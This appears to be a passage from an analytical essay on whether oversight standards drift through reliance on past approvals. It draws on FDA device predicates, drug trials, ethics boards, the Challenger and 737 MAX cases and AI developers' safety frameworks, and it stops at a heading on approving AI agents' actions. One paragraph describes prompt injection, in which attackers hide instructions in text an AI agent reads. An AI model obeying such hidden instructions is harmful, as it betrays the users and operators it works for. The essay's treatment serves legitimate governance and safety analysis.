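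This chain of clearances is better evidence of inherited error than of drift. It began with hip implants that performed worse than others, and reviewers checked only whether each later device was as good as an older one, even as other designs improved. The standard arguably failed because it did not change when evidence emerged against the original implants. The split predicate looks more like drift, because it allowed reviewers to clear a new combination based on separate approvals. In 2016 the FDA began to require full premarket approval for metal-on-metal hips.

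### Do recalled devices have recalled descendants?

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) gives some evidence of how common such chains are beyond the single hip implant. It examined 156 devices that had come through the 510(k) route and then had a class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I recalls are the most serious kind, for devices with a high probability of causing serious harm or death. (Device classes are numbered the opposite way, with class I the lowest risk.) The study identified predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those, or 44.1%, had a predicate with a class I recall of its own.

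That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often devices that were not recalled have recalled predicates. Kadakia and colleagues therefore also examined newer devices that used the 156 devices as predicates. They found 265, which relied on 104 of the 156. Devices with a recalled predicate were 6.40 times as likely to have a class I recall later as devices whose matched predicates had no such recall (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

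In *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, Everhart and colleagues (2023) studied 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 4,007 of them (11.4%) had a class I or class II recall. On average, an application cited 2.6 predicates, the newest 3.6 years old and the oldest 7.4.

| Feature of the application | Difference in the chance of recall (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
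|---|---|---|
| Three or more predicates under recall, compared with none | +9.31 | 2.84 to 15.77 |
| One standard deviation more predicates | +1.25 | 0.62 to 1.87 |
| Newest predicate one standard deviation older | −0.78 | −1.29 to −0.30 |

The first row applies to few devices, since only 0.8% of applications cited three or more predicates under recall. The second fits the worry about split predicates, but complicated devices may also need more predicates and break more often. Two things could explain the third, which is a little surprising because an old predicate might mean an outdated comparison. Faults in an older predicate have had more time to appear, and little may change in a field where nobody has needed a newer one.

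Neither study can establish that citing a bad predicate *causes* a later recall. Suppose that out of 1,000 predicates, 100 are pumps with a 20% chance of recall, and the other 900 are simple devices with a 1% chance. Each new device cites a predicate of its own type and has that type's chance of recall, and no flaw passes from one generation to the next. A new device with a recalled predicate still has a 14.1% chance of recall, because its predicate was probably a pump, while one with an unrecalled predicate has a 2.6% chance. The ratio is about 5.5, not far below what Kadakia and colleagues found.

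The matching should remove much of this effect, but only to the extent that the matched devices were equally risky. A company with poor quality control might also base its new products on its old ones. Or a recall might lead people to examine related devices more closely, revealing faults that would have gone unnoticed in other devices.

Even if faults do pass down the chain, the FDA's standard may not have drifted, because a copied flaw can cause repeated recalls under an unchanged standard. To show drift, a study would have to find that later devices in a chain are worse than earlier ones in ways the FDA would once have refused, and neither study measured that.

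### Evidence that the standard has held

Pai (2021), in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, tried to measure the standard more directly. Pai traced the ancestors of 2,721 devices cleared in 2020, for a total of 10,576 devices. Software turned each device's description and stated uses into a list of 500 numbers that roughly captured the meaning of the text. Comparing the lists for a device and its predicate gave a similarity score, where 1 means identical and 0 means entirely different. The average score changed little between 2003 and 2020, and Pai cautiously concluded that the standard for equivalence may not have changed.

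This counts against one kind of drift, in which the FDA accepts looser and looser comparisons. But the hospital panel went wrong without its comparisons getting looser, through a series of steps of about the same size. If each device has a similarity of 0.9 to its predicate, and the changes at each step are unrelated, the tenth device after the original has a similarity to it of only about 0.35, even though the average score per step stays the same.

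Pai's figures for a small family of devices that give patients nitric oxide gas show how widely similarity scores can vary around an average. Eleven devices cite the same predicate directly. The four with file numbers from 2007 and 2008 score between 0.70 and 0.83, and the seven from 2009 to 2012 score between 0.08 and 0.34. This sudden drop may only mean that someone rewrote the standard paperwork, which is another reason not to rely heavily on text comparisons. They can also miss physical changes, since a larger metal ball in an artificial hip would barely alter the description.

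Pai also looked at insulin pumps, which had the most complaints of any type of device. The pumps with class I recalls had descriptions quite unlike those of the pumps on sale, with an average similarity below 0.5. Pai suggests that the current pumps may therefore be free of the old faults, but nobody has established that similar descriptions reliably indicate similar faults.

Defenders of the 510(k) route can also point out that most cleared devices are never recalled. In Everhart and colleagues' sample, 88.6% had no class I or class II recall by the end of 2020. Many recalls also had nothing to do with the decision to clear the device. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) sorted 43,100 recalls of 510(k) devices by cause. Device design accounted for 14% and software design for 7%,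 but another 22% came from faulty materials or components and poor control of manufacturing, which comparing designs before sale wouldn't have caught.

This is a fair defence of the route as a whole. A new thermometer that works like the old ones doesn't need a clinical trial, and requiring one would delay useful products for little gain. But as evidence about drift, the defence has the same weakness as the hospital panel's quiet half-years, because faults can go unreported. An overall rate for devices cleared across sixteen years also doesn't show whether the later ones are riskier than the earlier ones.

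### AI devices with ancestors that had no AI

The comparison is harder for AI devices, because a new device may work completely differently from its predicate. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, examined the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third had an immediate predicate without AI. The AI's task also changed often along the chain of predicates, especially in radiology, so a program for measuring an organ might be an ancestor of one for detecting disease in it. By 2023, only a few recalls might have involved the AI itself.

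Two later studies examined whether AI devices without clinical evidence are more likely to be recalled. This matters because a 510(k) clearance doesn't require a company to test its device on patients. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recalls. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Forty-three percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the share for 510(k) devices in general, which suggests that some of these faults could have been found before clearance.

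*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices, 43 of which had a recall by August 2024.

| Evidence from a clinical study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw difference was roughly threefold, but it shrank once Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features of the devices. Devices with missing information then had an estimated 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with a reported study. The 95% credible interval, the range with a 95% probability of containing the true ratio under their model, ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. Ren and colleagues still describe this as a higher risk, because they had decided to use that description for any ratio with at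 least an 80% probability of being above 1.

Hardware is a likely reason for the shrinkage. Among products that combine software with a physical device, 12.1% had a recall, compared with 2.1% of products that were software alone. A scanner that uses AI can fail in many ways unrelated to the AI. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty, but not for hardware, so their figure of 2.8 may be too high. Ren and colleagues' figure could be too low, because their model also adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers had reported. If poor validation leads to problems that then lead to recalls, this adjustment hides part of the effect of poor validation.

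Recalls may also be a poor way to find faults in AI. Chen and colleagues attributed 42% of 162 recalls of AI devices to software design, compared with 7% for 510(k) devices in general, though that category also includes ordinary software bugs. Users complain when a program crashes, but the hospital may never find out if it overlooks one tumour in fifty that a radiologist would have caught, in which case the program remains eligible as a predicate.

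### Where the FDA's advice on predicates stands

In its 2023 draft guidance, the FDA proposed four tests for choosing among eligible predicates. The manufacturer should prefer one that

- the FDA cleared on the basis of well-established testing methods
- has continued to perform as safely as expected
- has no unresolved safety problems in its design or use
- has had no recall because of its design.

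The last three would bring some outcomes back into a process that can otherwise leave them out. The FDA had earlier considered discouraging predicates more than ten years old, but dropped the idea after public comments, partly because an old implant may have a long safety record. In one of the draft's worked examples, the preferred predicate is a spinal implant with 15 years on the market rather than one with three. That fits Everhart and colleagues' finding about the age of predicates.

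The proposal is a weak check on drift, though, because it isn't binding and doesn't change the legal test for equivalence. The manufacturer chooses the predicate, and the records it would search depend on hospitals and companies reporting problems. In another of the draft's examples, the only eligible predicate has had a design-related recall. The manufacturer may still use that device if it explains how its testing dealt with the fault.

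The draft has also made little visible progress. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the device center's plan for the year to September 2026, lists it under "Under Construction". According to the accompanying web page, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*, this list is for documents the center intends to develop as resources permit. It ranks below two lists of documents planned for publication that year. Proposed guidance on clinical data in 510(k) applications and on evidence for implants was on the same list. The center aims to finalise, withdraw or otherwise act on 80% of its drafts within three years of the end of public comments. For the predicate draft, that period ends in December 2026.

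The FDA moved guidance on AI-enabled devices from its second-tier list for fiscal 2026 to its top priorities for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. It also plans to draft advice on generative AI. It has asked for comments on a "competency-based" approach to generative AI devices, as RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports. If this approach came to mean testing every device on the same tasks, it could provide a fixed reference that doesn't depend on earlier clearances.

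### Drugs that may be slightly worse than the last

Drug regulators face a similar problem. Once a disease has an effective treatment, giving trial patients a placebo is often unethical, so researchers compare a new drug with the existing one. In a *non-inferiority trial*, they try to show that the new drug is not worse by more than a set margin. This margin is an explicit number, unlike the device test's unstated tolerance for small differences.

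Suppose half of patients recover without treatment and 70% recover on the current drug. Regulators accept a replacement if a trial can rule out, with the usual statistical confidence, that it is 5 or more percentage points worse. Each new drug then becomes the comparison for the next. If every replacement is truly 2 points worse than the one before, which is well within the margin, 50% of patients will recover on the tenth, the same as without treatment.

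How likely this is depends on the trials and on which drugs companies test in them. With about 1,770 patients in each group, a drug's chance of passing would be roughly as follows.

| True difference from the current drug | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 4 points better | more than 99% |
| No difference | 90% |
| 2 points worse | 49% |
| 4 points worse | 9% |

So approved drugs can get worse over time if most new drugs are slightly worse than the old ones. But if new drugs are equally likely to be 4 points better, equally good or 4 points worse, most of the worse ones fail, and the average drug that passes is about 1.8 points better than its predecessor. Approved drugs then improve over time, even though the rule tolerates small losses.

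Non-inferiority trials rely on the assumption that the old drug still works as well as it did when researchers first tested it, which statisticians call the constancy assumption. In *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated long series of such trials under a range of conditions. They found that bio-creep, a gradual slide towards useless drugs, was rare when the constancy assumption held but a real danger when it failed.

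In the example, the current drug's benefit might fall from 20 points to zero if bacteria became resistant to it. A useless new drug would then be as good as the current one and would usually pass. The trial would accurately measure the difference between the two drugs but would not show that neither worked.

This result is somewhat encouraging for reviewing bodies because it suggests that a chain of comparisons can stay reliable when each one measures real outcomes in enough people. Most 510(k) clearances don't do that, and neither did the hospital panel. The result also points to the danger that an old approval may no longer be a good reference. Careful comparison can't remove that danger, so someone has to recheck the old approval occasionally.

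### How ethics boards use their own past decisions

Ethics boards have no legal duty to name a predicate. US rules require them to ensure that the risks of a study are reasonable in relation to its expected benefits, but don't specify how much risk is reasonable. In *Behind Closed Doors* (2012), the sociologist and historian Laura Stark investigated how boards make that judgment. She sat in on the meetings of three US boards over about a year and interviewed the chairs of others. She also studied the archives of the National Institutes of Health, where this kind of group review took shape after the Second World War.

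Stark saw board members settle new cases by recalling how they had handled ones that seemed similar. She called these earlier decisions "local precedents". They saved time, kept the board consistent, and let members reach a decision even when they disagreed about principles. For example, members who can't agree on how much distress is acceptable may still agree that a new questionnaire is like one they reviewed last spring.

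The precedents were local because each board knew only its own. Boards generally meet in private and don't publish their reasoning, and no higher body reconciles their decisions as an appeals court does for judges. For example, one board's first study of bereaved people might upset a participant, leading the board to require a counsellor to be present, both in that study and in later studies of grief. Another board, whose first such study goes smoothly, might ask only for a helpline number on the consent form. Ten years later, each board could be consistent with its own past decisions and still give a different answer to the same proposal, even if the two boards have the same values and equally careful members.

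Stark's account comes closer than any other evidence here to directly showing reviewers learning from past approvals. But three boards are a small sample, and seeing members cite an old case doesn't show whether they would have decided differently without it. She studied how boards reach decisions and why those decisions vary, not whether any board became more lenient or stricter over time. Disagreement between boards doesn't show drift either, just as disagreement between the NeurIPS committees didn't.

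Since 2020, US rules have required most federally funded studies that run at several domestic sites to use a single ethics board. This spares researchers contradictory demands, but it also means that fewer proposals go before two boards, which had been one of the few ways to notice that boards' standards had diverged.

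## Case studies of accidents, and what they imply for AI release decisions

The files on the Space Shuttle *Challenger* come closest to showing a reviewing body loosen its standard one ruling at a time, which none of the earlier records shows. They come closest because NASA reviewed the same part before many successive flights and often recorded why it accepted what it found. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

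### How reviewers came to accept damaged seals

The shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint against hot gas from the burning fuel. Engineers didn't expect the gas to touch the rings. When it did, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986).

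Before each flight, NASA considered problems from earlier flights in a series of meetings called the Flight Readiness Review. The early meetings took place at Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, and the last at NASA headquarters. The main steps below come from an appendix in which the Rogers Commission listed the damage after each flight and how later reviews treated it.

| Flight | Damage to O-rings | Treatment in later reviews |
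|---|---|---|
| 2 (November 1981) | Primary ring in a segment joint eroded by 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) | No mention before flight 3 |
| 6 (April 1983) | Heat reached primary rings in both nozzle joints | No mention before flight 7 |
| 10 (February 1984) | Erosion of 0.040 inches in a segment joint and 0.039 in a nozzle joint | "Acceptable" |
| 12 (August 1984) | Erosion in two joints, and the first soot past a primary ring | "Allowable" |
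| 15 (January 1985) | Soot past primary rings in four joints, and the first heat damage to a backup ring | "Acceptable risk" |
| 17 (April 1985) | Nozzle primary ring eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed; backup ring eroded by 0.032 | "Closed" at headquarters; Marshall imposed a launch constraint and then waived it |
| 20 (August 1985) | Nozzle ring eroded by 0.064 inches | "Within experience base" |
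| 22 (October 1985) | Nozzle ring eroded by 0.075 inches; soot in two segment joints | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 23 (November 1985) | Erosion in both nozzle joints, with soot in one | "No 61-B flight anomalies" (61-B was flight 23) |

Engineers found erosion or heat damage after two of the first nine flights and twelve of the next fifteen. But in the segment joints, one of which failed on *Challenger*, the worst erosion before the accident was on flight 2. Reviewers widened the accepted range mainly by accepting new kinds of damage rather than deeper erosion. They first accepted erosion of a primary ring, then soot that had slipped past one, and finally a primary ring that had never sealed.

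Reviewers first explicitly accepted ring erosion in March 1984, and they had an engineering argument for it. Thiokol calculated that hot gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed at about three times the motor's pressure. The margin was only about 5%, but reviewers were at least comparing the damage with a test result.

Ring damage on Flight 17 far exceeded the calculated limit. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained that the limit assumed a ring that had sealed. This one never had, and putty in the joint had probably hidden the fault during a low-pressure leak check. To fix this, NASA raised the pressure of the check, but higher pressure could blow holes in the putty that let jets of hot gas reach the rings. The inspection therefore caused some of the growing damage. As the pressure of the nozzle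 check rose in two steps, the share of flights with nozzle-ring problems went from 12% to 56% and then 88%.

Marshall also placed a launch constraint on the problem. In practice, Mulloy explained, this meant checking whether the latest damage was within the "experience base" and whether the earlier reasons for accepting it still held, rather than banning flights. He waived the constraint for six flights in a row and then for *Challenger*. In December 1985, a Thiokol engineer requested that the problem be closed, although nobody had yet fixed the joint. He told the Commission he did this "because I was asked to do it."

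In March 1984, the shuttle reviewers compared erosion with a laboratory test, but by November 1985 they were comparing it with what they had previously accepted. This change is the best evidence of drift in the shuttle files, because each acceptance widened the range reviewers used to judge the next case. Some of the earlier widening had better support. For example, Thiokol found that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches missing, which is a legitimate reason to tolerate more erosion. The hospital panel changed its reference point in the same way when it stopped comparing agents with doctors' notes.

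### What the reviewers left out

The backup ring was supposed to make damage to the primary ring tolerable. But in December 1982, Marshall had reclassified the joint as one where failure of the primary ring alone could destroy the shuttle. Pressure could bend the joint and unseat the backup. Reviewers still cited the backup as a reason to fly. After flight 15, Thiokol and Mulloy warned in an 18-page briefing at Marshall that cold made leaks more likely. Nine days later, headquarters got a brief summary that listed the risk as acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy" and left out temperature.

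Flight 15 had been the coldest before *Challenger*, with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C). *Challenger*'s were at 31°F (−1°C). On the night before the launch, managers looked only at the temperatures of flights with damage and saw no pattern. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights and found an obvious one. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage in the segment joints, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

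Engineers were able to inspect the boosters from 23 of the 24 flights, and they found damaged segment joints on seven. The four coldest flights were all among those seven, and the chance of that would be about 1 in 250 if temperature made no difference. That figure overstates the evidence a little, because investigators who already know about an accident can search through many variables for one that fits. But Thiokol had raised the issue of temperature a year earlier, and anyone could have drawn the full chart with the data available that night.

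NASA couldn't blame selective outcomes for this, since it had the results for its undamaged flights and left them out.

NASA could also consult the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, wrote in an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, that 121 of nearly 2,900 had failed and that special care might reduce the rate to slightly below 1 in 100. Even at 1 in 100 per booster, the chance of 24 flights without a booster failure was about 62%, so the shuttle's clean booster record lent little support to the managers' estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle.

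### The same decline in the engines, but not in the software

Feynman wanted to know whether the seals were a special case, so he also examined the shuttle's main engines. To certify an engine for a given running time, NASA seems to have first required two sample engines to run for twice that long without failure. US aviation regulators count a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but when blades in the shuttle's engines cracked, NASA kept using them and set the limit at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, which was when the earliest crack had appeared.

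The safety factor of two had disappeared, and a blade could now run for as long as it had taken an earlier blade to crack. In later tests, blades cracked after 1,150 seconds. Some people argued that only a completely fractured blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman described a "gradually decreasing strictness" in the criteria NASA used to certify flights.

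He found no such decline in the checking of the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each new version as a hostile customer would, and an error found at this stage caused serious concern even though nobody had flown with it. The testers had found only about six such errors. Managers had recently suggested cutting back on these expensive tests, so the software team was under pressure too.

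The shuttle's software is the nearest thing to a control group for its boosters, because both came from the same programme. Software reviewers regularly learned what faults the code actually had from people whose job was to find them, whereas booster reviewers mostly saw whether the last shuttle had come back. The comparison is imperfect because a team can crash a program a thousand times in a simulator but can't test-fire that many boosters.

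### Did managers knowingly gamble?

After studying the archives, Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who coined the term *normalization of deviance*, rejected the common view that NASA's managers had understood the danger of launching Challenger and gambled to keep to their schedule. She had initially shared that view. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that she was looking for an example of organisational misconduct and thought she had found one.

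In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Vaughan draws on interviews and more than 200,000 documents to reject the gambling theory. First, in her reading, the actions the Commission treated as rule violations had followed NASA's rules. Second, engineers as well as managers had recommended flying after each case of damage. They would find a cause specific to that flight, fix it, and often see the next shuttle return undamaged. They saw a series of weak or mixed signals that later looked like a clear trend.

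Vaughan gives three reasons why people kept accepting the risk. The engineers and managers who worked on the boosters had come to share the belief that the design was an acceptable risk, and they judged each new problem in light of it. NASA's wider culture reinforced that belief, because people who met the schedule and followed every procedure felt they were doing their jobs properly. The third reason is *structural secrecy*, her term for how the ordinary division of work in a large organisation keeps people from seeing what others know. Reviewers at headquarters were responsible for a vehicle with 60 million parts and could question only what the booster team showed them.

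These forces also affected the debate the night before the launch. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather, but they had assembled their charts in a hurry, and NASA managers found errors in them. During a break in the conference call, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. People at the other two sites didn't know that the engineers still objected. All but one of the engineers left the call expecting more damage to the boosters, but not a catastrophe. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative.

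Feynman and Vaughan answer different questions about the launch decisions, although they seem to disagree directly. Feynman was judging whether the reasoning was sound, and Vaughan was explaining what people believed. Feynman compared the decisions to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot is little comfort for the next. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan's reply that nobody was playing Russian roulette, because engineering analysis as well as earlier success had convinced people that flying was safe. Feynman also thought poorly of that analysis, since NASA had fitted its erosion formula to data so scattered that erosion of twice the predicted amount would have been unsurprising. The erosion on flight 17 was almost exactly twice the predicted amount.

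Vaughan's claim that nobody broke the rules is harder to accept in full. NASA required Marshall to tell the next level of management about launch constraints, and the Commission found that it hadn't. Not everyone came to see the damage as normal, either. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in July 1985 that the joint could cause a catastrophe, and a colleague began a report that October with the word "HELP!" Even so, the record better supports the view that managers sincerely misjudged the risk than the view that they knew it and didn't care. The near-miss experiments suggest how people can make such a mistake honestly.

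If Vaughan is right, threatening reviewers with punishment won't prevent this kind of failure, because people who think a launch is safe don't expect to be punished for approving it.

### What Columbia and the 737 MAX add

In January 2003, foam insulation broke off the fuel tank of the Space Shuttle *Columbia* during launch and hit its left wing. The shuttle broke apart on its return on 1 February, killing all seven people aboard. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers had seen foam come loose on at least 30 earlier missions. A few months before the accident, NASA had downgraded the problem from an "in-flight anomaly" to an "action item".

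Sedlar and colleagues describe a 2013 analysis in which the number of reported anomalies fell over the missions before each shuttle disaster, including *Columbia*. The analysts thought NASA had probably stopped reporting familiar problems without solving them. Some of the decline could also be real improvement, since engineers do fix things. As with the hospital's incident log, we can't tell from the number of reports whether problems were fixed or just went unreported.

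The Boeing 737 MAX shows how precedent can affect a product before anyone reviews it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing fitted larger engines to an existing aircraft instead of designing a new one. If regulators certified the result as a variant of the older 737, airlines could avoid expensive simulator training for pilots. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to make the new aircraft handle like the old one, and it added software called MCAS to compensate for the differences. Faulty sensor data caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

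MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing then gave it more authority and let it depend on a single sensor, and each change was assessed and found acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers who objected. The MCAS case is weaker evidence of drift than the O-rings, since a regulator that relies on the manufacturer's analysis may approve a dangerous design because it never learns of the danger, even if its own standard hasn't changed.

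### The trouble with starting from accidents

All of these cases became famous because people died. Suppose 800 of 1,000 organisations justify risks by pointing to past success, and the other 200 never do. If 2% of each group has a disaster, investigators will find this reasoning in 16 of the 20 disasters, although in this example it makes no difference to safety. To learn whether the reasoning is dangerous, they would also have to study the 980 organisations that had no disaster.

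Hindsight makes this worse. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind* (2024), an article on drift in healthcare, notes that early warning signs seem to turn up after every major accident. They would probably turn up in many safe organisations too, if anyone searched as hard. For example, NASA relaxed its rules for the shuttle's turbine blades in much the same way as its rules for O-rings, yet all three main engines worked perfectly on *Challenger*'s last flight. A new blade shape may have solved the cracking in the blades. Without the accident, few people outside NASA would have heard of either problem.

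The systematic review by Sedlar and colleagues can't fill this gap. They found 147 papers in four databases and kept 33 on industries such as aviation, healthcare and nuclear power. The recurring themes were production pressure, workplace culture, growing tolerance of risk and an absence of bad consequences. They did not use a standard tool to assess the quality of the evidence because most of the papers were conceptual, and they describe their framework as preliminary.

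The review also excluded papers that didn't discuss normalization of deviance or the related idea of risk normalization. Barkett and colleagues cite it as consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector it examined, and take this to suggest that the dynamics are structural in risky organisations generally. But because the review included only papers that discuss these ideas, they would appear in every sector it covered. It doesn't show how many organisations behave this way or how often the behaviour ends in an accident.

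The case studies show how a standard can drift, but they are weaker evidence of how often it does. The shuttle files establish that competent people can replace a test with their own record of past approvals without noticing, which is enough reason to look for the same substitution elsewhere.

### The argument that AI developers are drifting

In September 2026, Barkett and colleagues argued that four mechanisms from past disasters now operate together at the leading AI companies. Their cases are *Challenger*, the 737 MAX, and the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

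| Mechanism | In the accidents | In AI development, according to Barkett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's schedule left engineers having to prove that a launch was unsafe | Competition between companies and countries leaves people who urge caution having to prove their case |
| False assurance from prior success | Each shuttle that returned made the next approval easier | Each model released without catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to argue for |
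| Structural secrecy | Information about faults at Three Mile Island didn't reach people who could act on it | Safety teams' findings may not reach the people who decide on releases, or may not bind them |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the regulator's work | Developers write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies |

A standard could drift under pressure, secrecy and weak oversight, but finding these conditions doesn't show that it has. Only the claim about prior success, that each uneventful release lowers the standard for the next, directly concerns standards built on past approvals, and it has the weakest support. Barkett and colleagues support it only with a general report on AI from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They don't examine any release decision in detail.

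They acknowledge this, writing that "consistency is not proof" and that the same events could reflect companies learning under difficult conditions. They suggest that future work could test whether changes to developers' safety policies follow new information about safety, as expected if developers are learning, or competitive events such as a rival's release, as expected if they are normalising risk.

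The security researcher Johann Rehberger made a narrower argument in a 2025 essay, and Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* quotes its main points. Rehberger worries that companies let AI models take consequential actions even though outsiders can manipulate the models, for example by hiding instructions in text they will read (prompt injection). Usually nothing bad happens, so companies become less careful and come to mistake "the absence of a successful attack" for good security.

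Rehberger's argument has an advantage over the O-ring analogy because past success is even weaker evidence of safety against attackers than against hot gas. Criminals may ignore an AI agent until access to bank accounts makes it worth attacking, whereas the risk from hot gas doesn't depend on a system's value. But Rehberger, too, describes a tendency without measuring it.

### How the developers' exceptions grew

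Developers' safety frameworks provide some material for the test. Each one lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company will have in place before it trains or releases a model with them. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and all three have since revised theirs.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed most clearly in how it responds to less careful competitors. In the first version, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In the October 2024 version, it said it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. In version 3.0, from February 2026, it dropped the commitment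 to stop on its own if its safeguards weren't ready, and presented some of the stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry.

OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. To do so, it has to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

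These changes look like normalization by the test Barkett and colleagues propose, because they concern competitors and not the safety of any model. But a competitor's behaviour can be relevant evidence. If a dangerous model is already widely available, withholding a second one prevents less harm than withholding the first. The companies also announced these changes and gave reasons, whereas NASA's reviewers widened their range without deciding to. Anthropic's successive exceptions loosened its commitments, but they count as drift only if the argument about competitors is wrong or justifies less than the company claims.

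These exceptions give standards a new way to drift, because a rival's release can serve as a precedent. If every developer followed OpenAI's conditions, each would have to remain somewhat safer than the company it was responding to, but all of their standards could still fall to just above the level of the least careful developer. A company could relax its standard without any new evidence that its own model was safe.

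### Other revisions, some of them stricter

A smaller change at Anthropic is a better candidate for drift. On 14 May 2025, the company narrowed the security standard for its third safety level, ASL-3, so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders, such as some employees with access to systems that handle the model. Eight days later, it announced that Claude Opus 4 would be the first model to need that level. This resembles the turbine-blade limit, because Anthropic narrowed the requirement just before having to meet it and did not point to new evidence that insiders had become less dangerous. Still, this was one openly published change, and Anthropic might reasonably have decided that defending against such insiders belonged at a higher level.

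In October 2024, Anthropic also extended the maximum interval between its full assessments from three months of improvements to six. It said the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. That is evidence about how well the tests work, so the change isn't drift if the extra time produced better tests.

Developers have also moved in opposite directions. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangers its framework tracks, leaving it to other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list. The two companies had access to much the same research but disagreed about what belongs in a framework, which doesn't suggest that the industry's standards are all moving in one direction.

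Release documents also compare new models with old ones. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, it said the model was not "notably more capable" than Claude Opus 4 and so didn't require a full assessment, though it ran many of the tests anyway. This argument relies on the earlier model's assessment, which is stronger evidence than the model having been used without incident.

The choice of comparison also matters. Anthropic compared each new model with the last one to undergo a full assessment, and one trigger for a new assessment was a fourfold increase in effective computing power. Suppose each release used 1.5 times as much as the one before. A company that compared each model only with its predecessor would never reach the trigger, but one that compared it with the last fully assessed model would reach it on the fourth release after that assessment. The FDA's route for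 medical devices has no such rule, and neither did the hospital panel.

In some cases, AI developers have placed the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that it did. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence. The night before the *Challenger* launch, by contrast, the engineers had to prove that flying was unsafe. The two companies' precautions are only limited evidence against drift in oversight standards, because both still released their products.

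A stronger example comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay in training. This suggests that standards don't always loosen as uneventful releases accumulate, though it is a single decision that the company can reverse.

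Just as the hospital panel could use its old files to test for drift, developers could test for it more directly by applying their first frameworks to their newest models and explaining any result that differs.

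## How people approve the actions of AI agents

Many AI agents ask for approval before they act, so a person supervising one may approve or reject dozens or hundreds of actions a day. Companies decide whether to release an AI model every few months. Developers can count the decisions about agents' actions and even plant dangerous requests among the real ones, so there is far more data on these decisions than on releases, although some of it is easy to misread.

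### What the person sees and never learns

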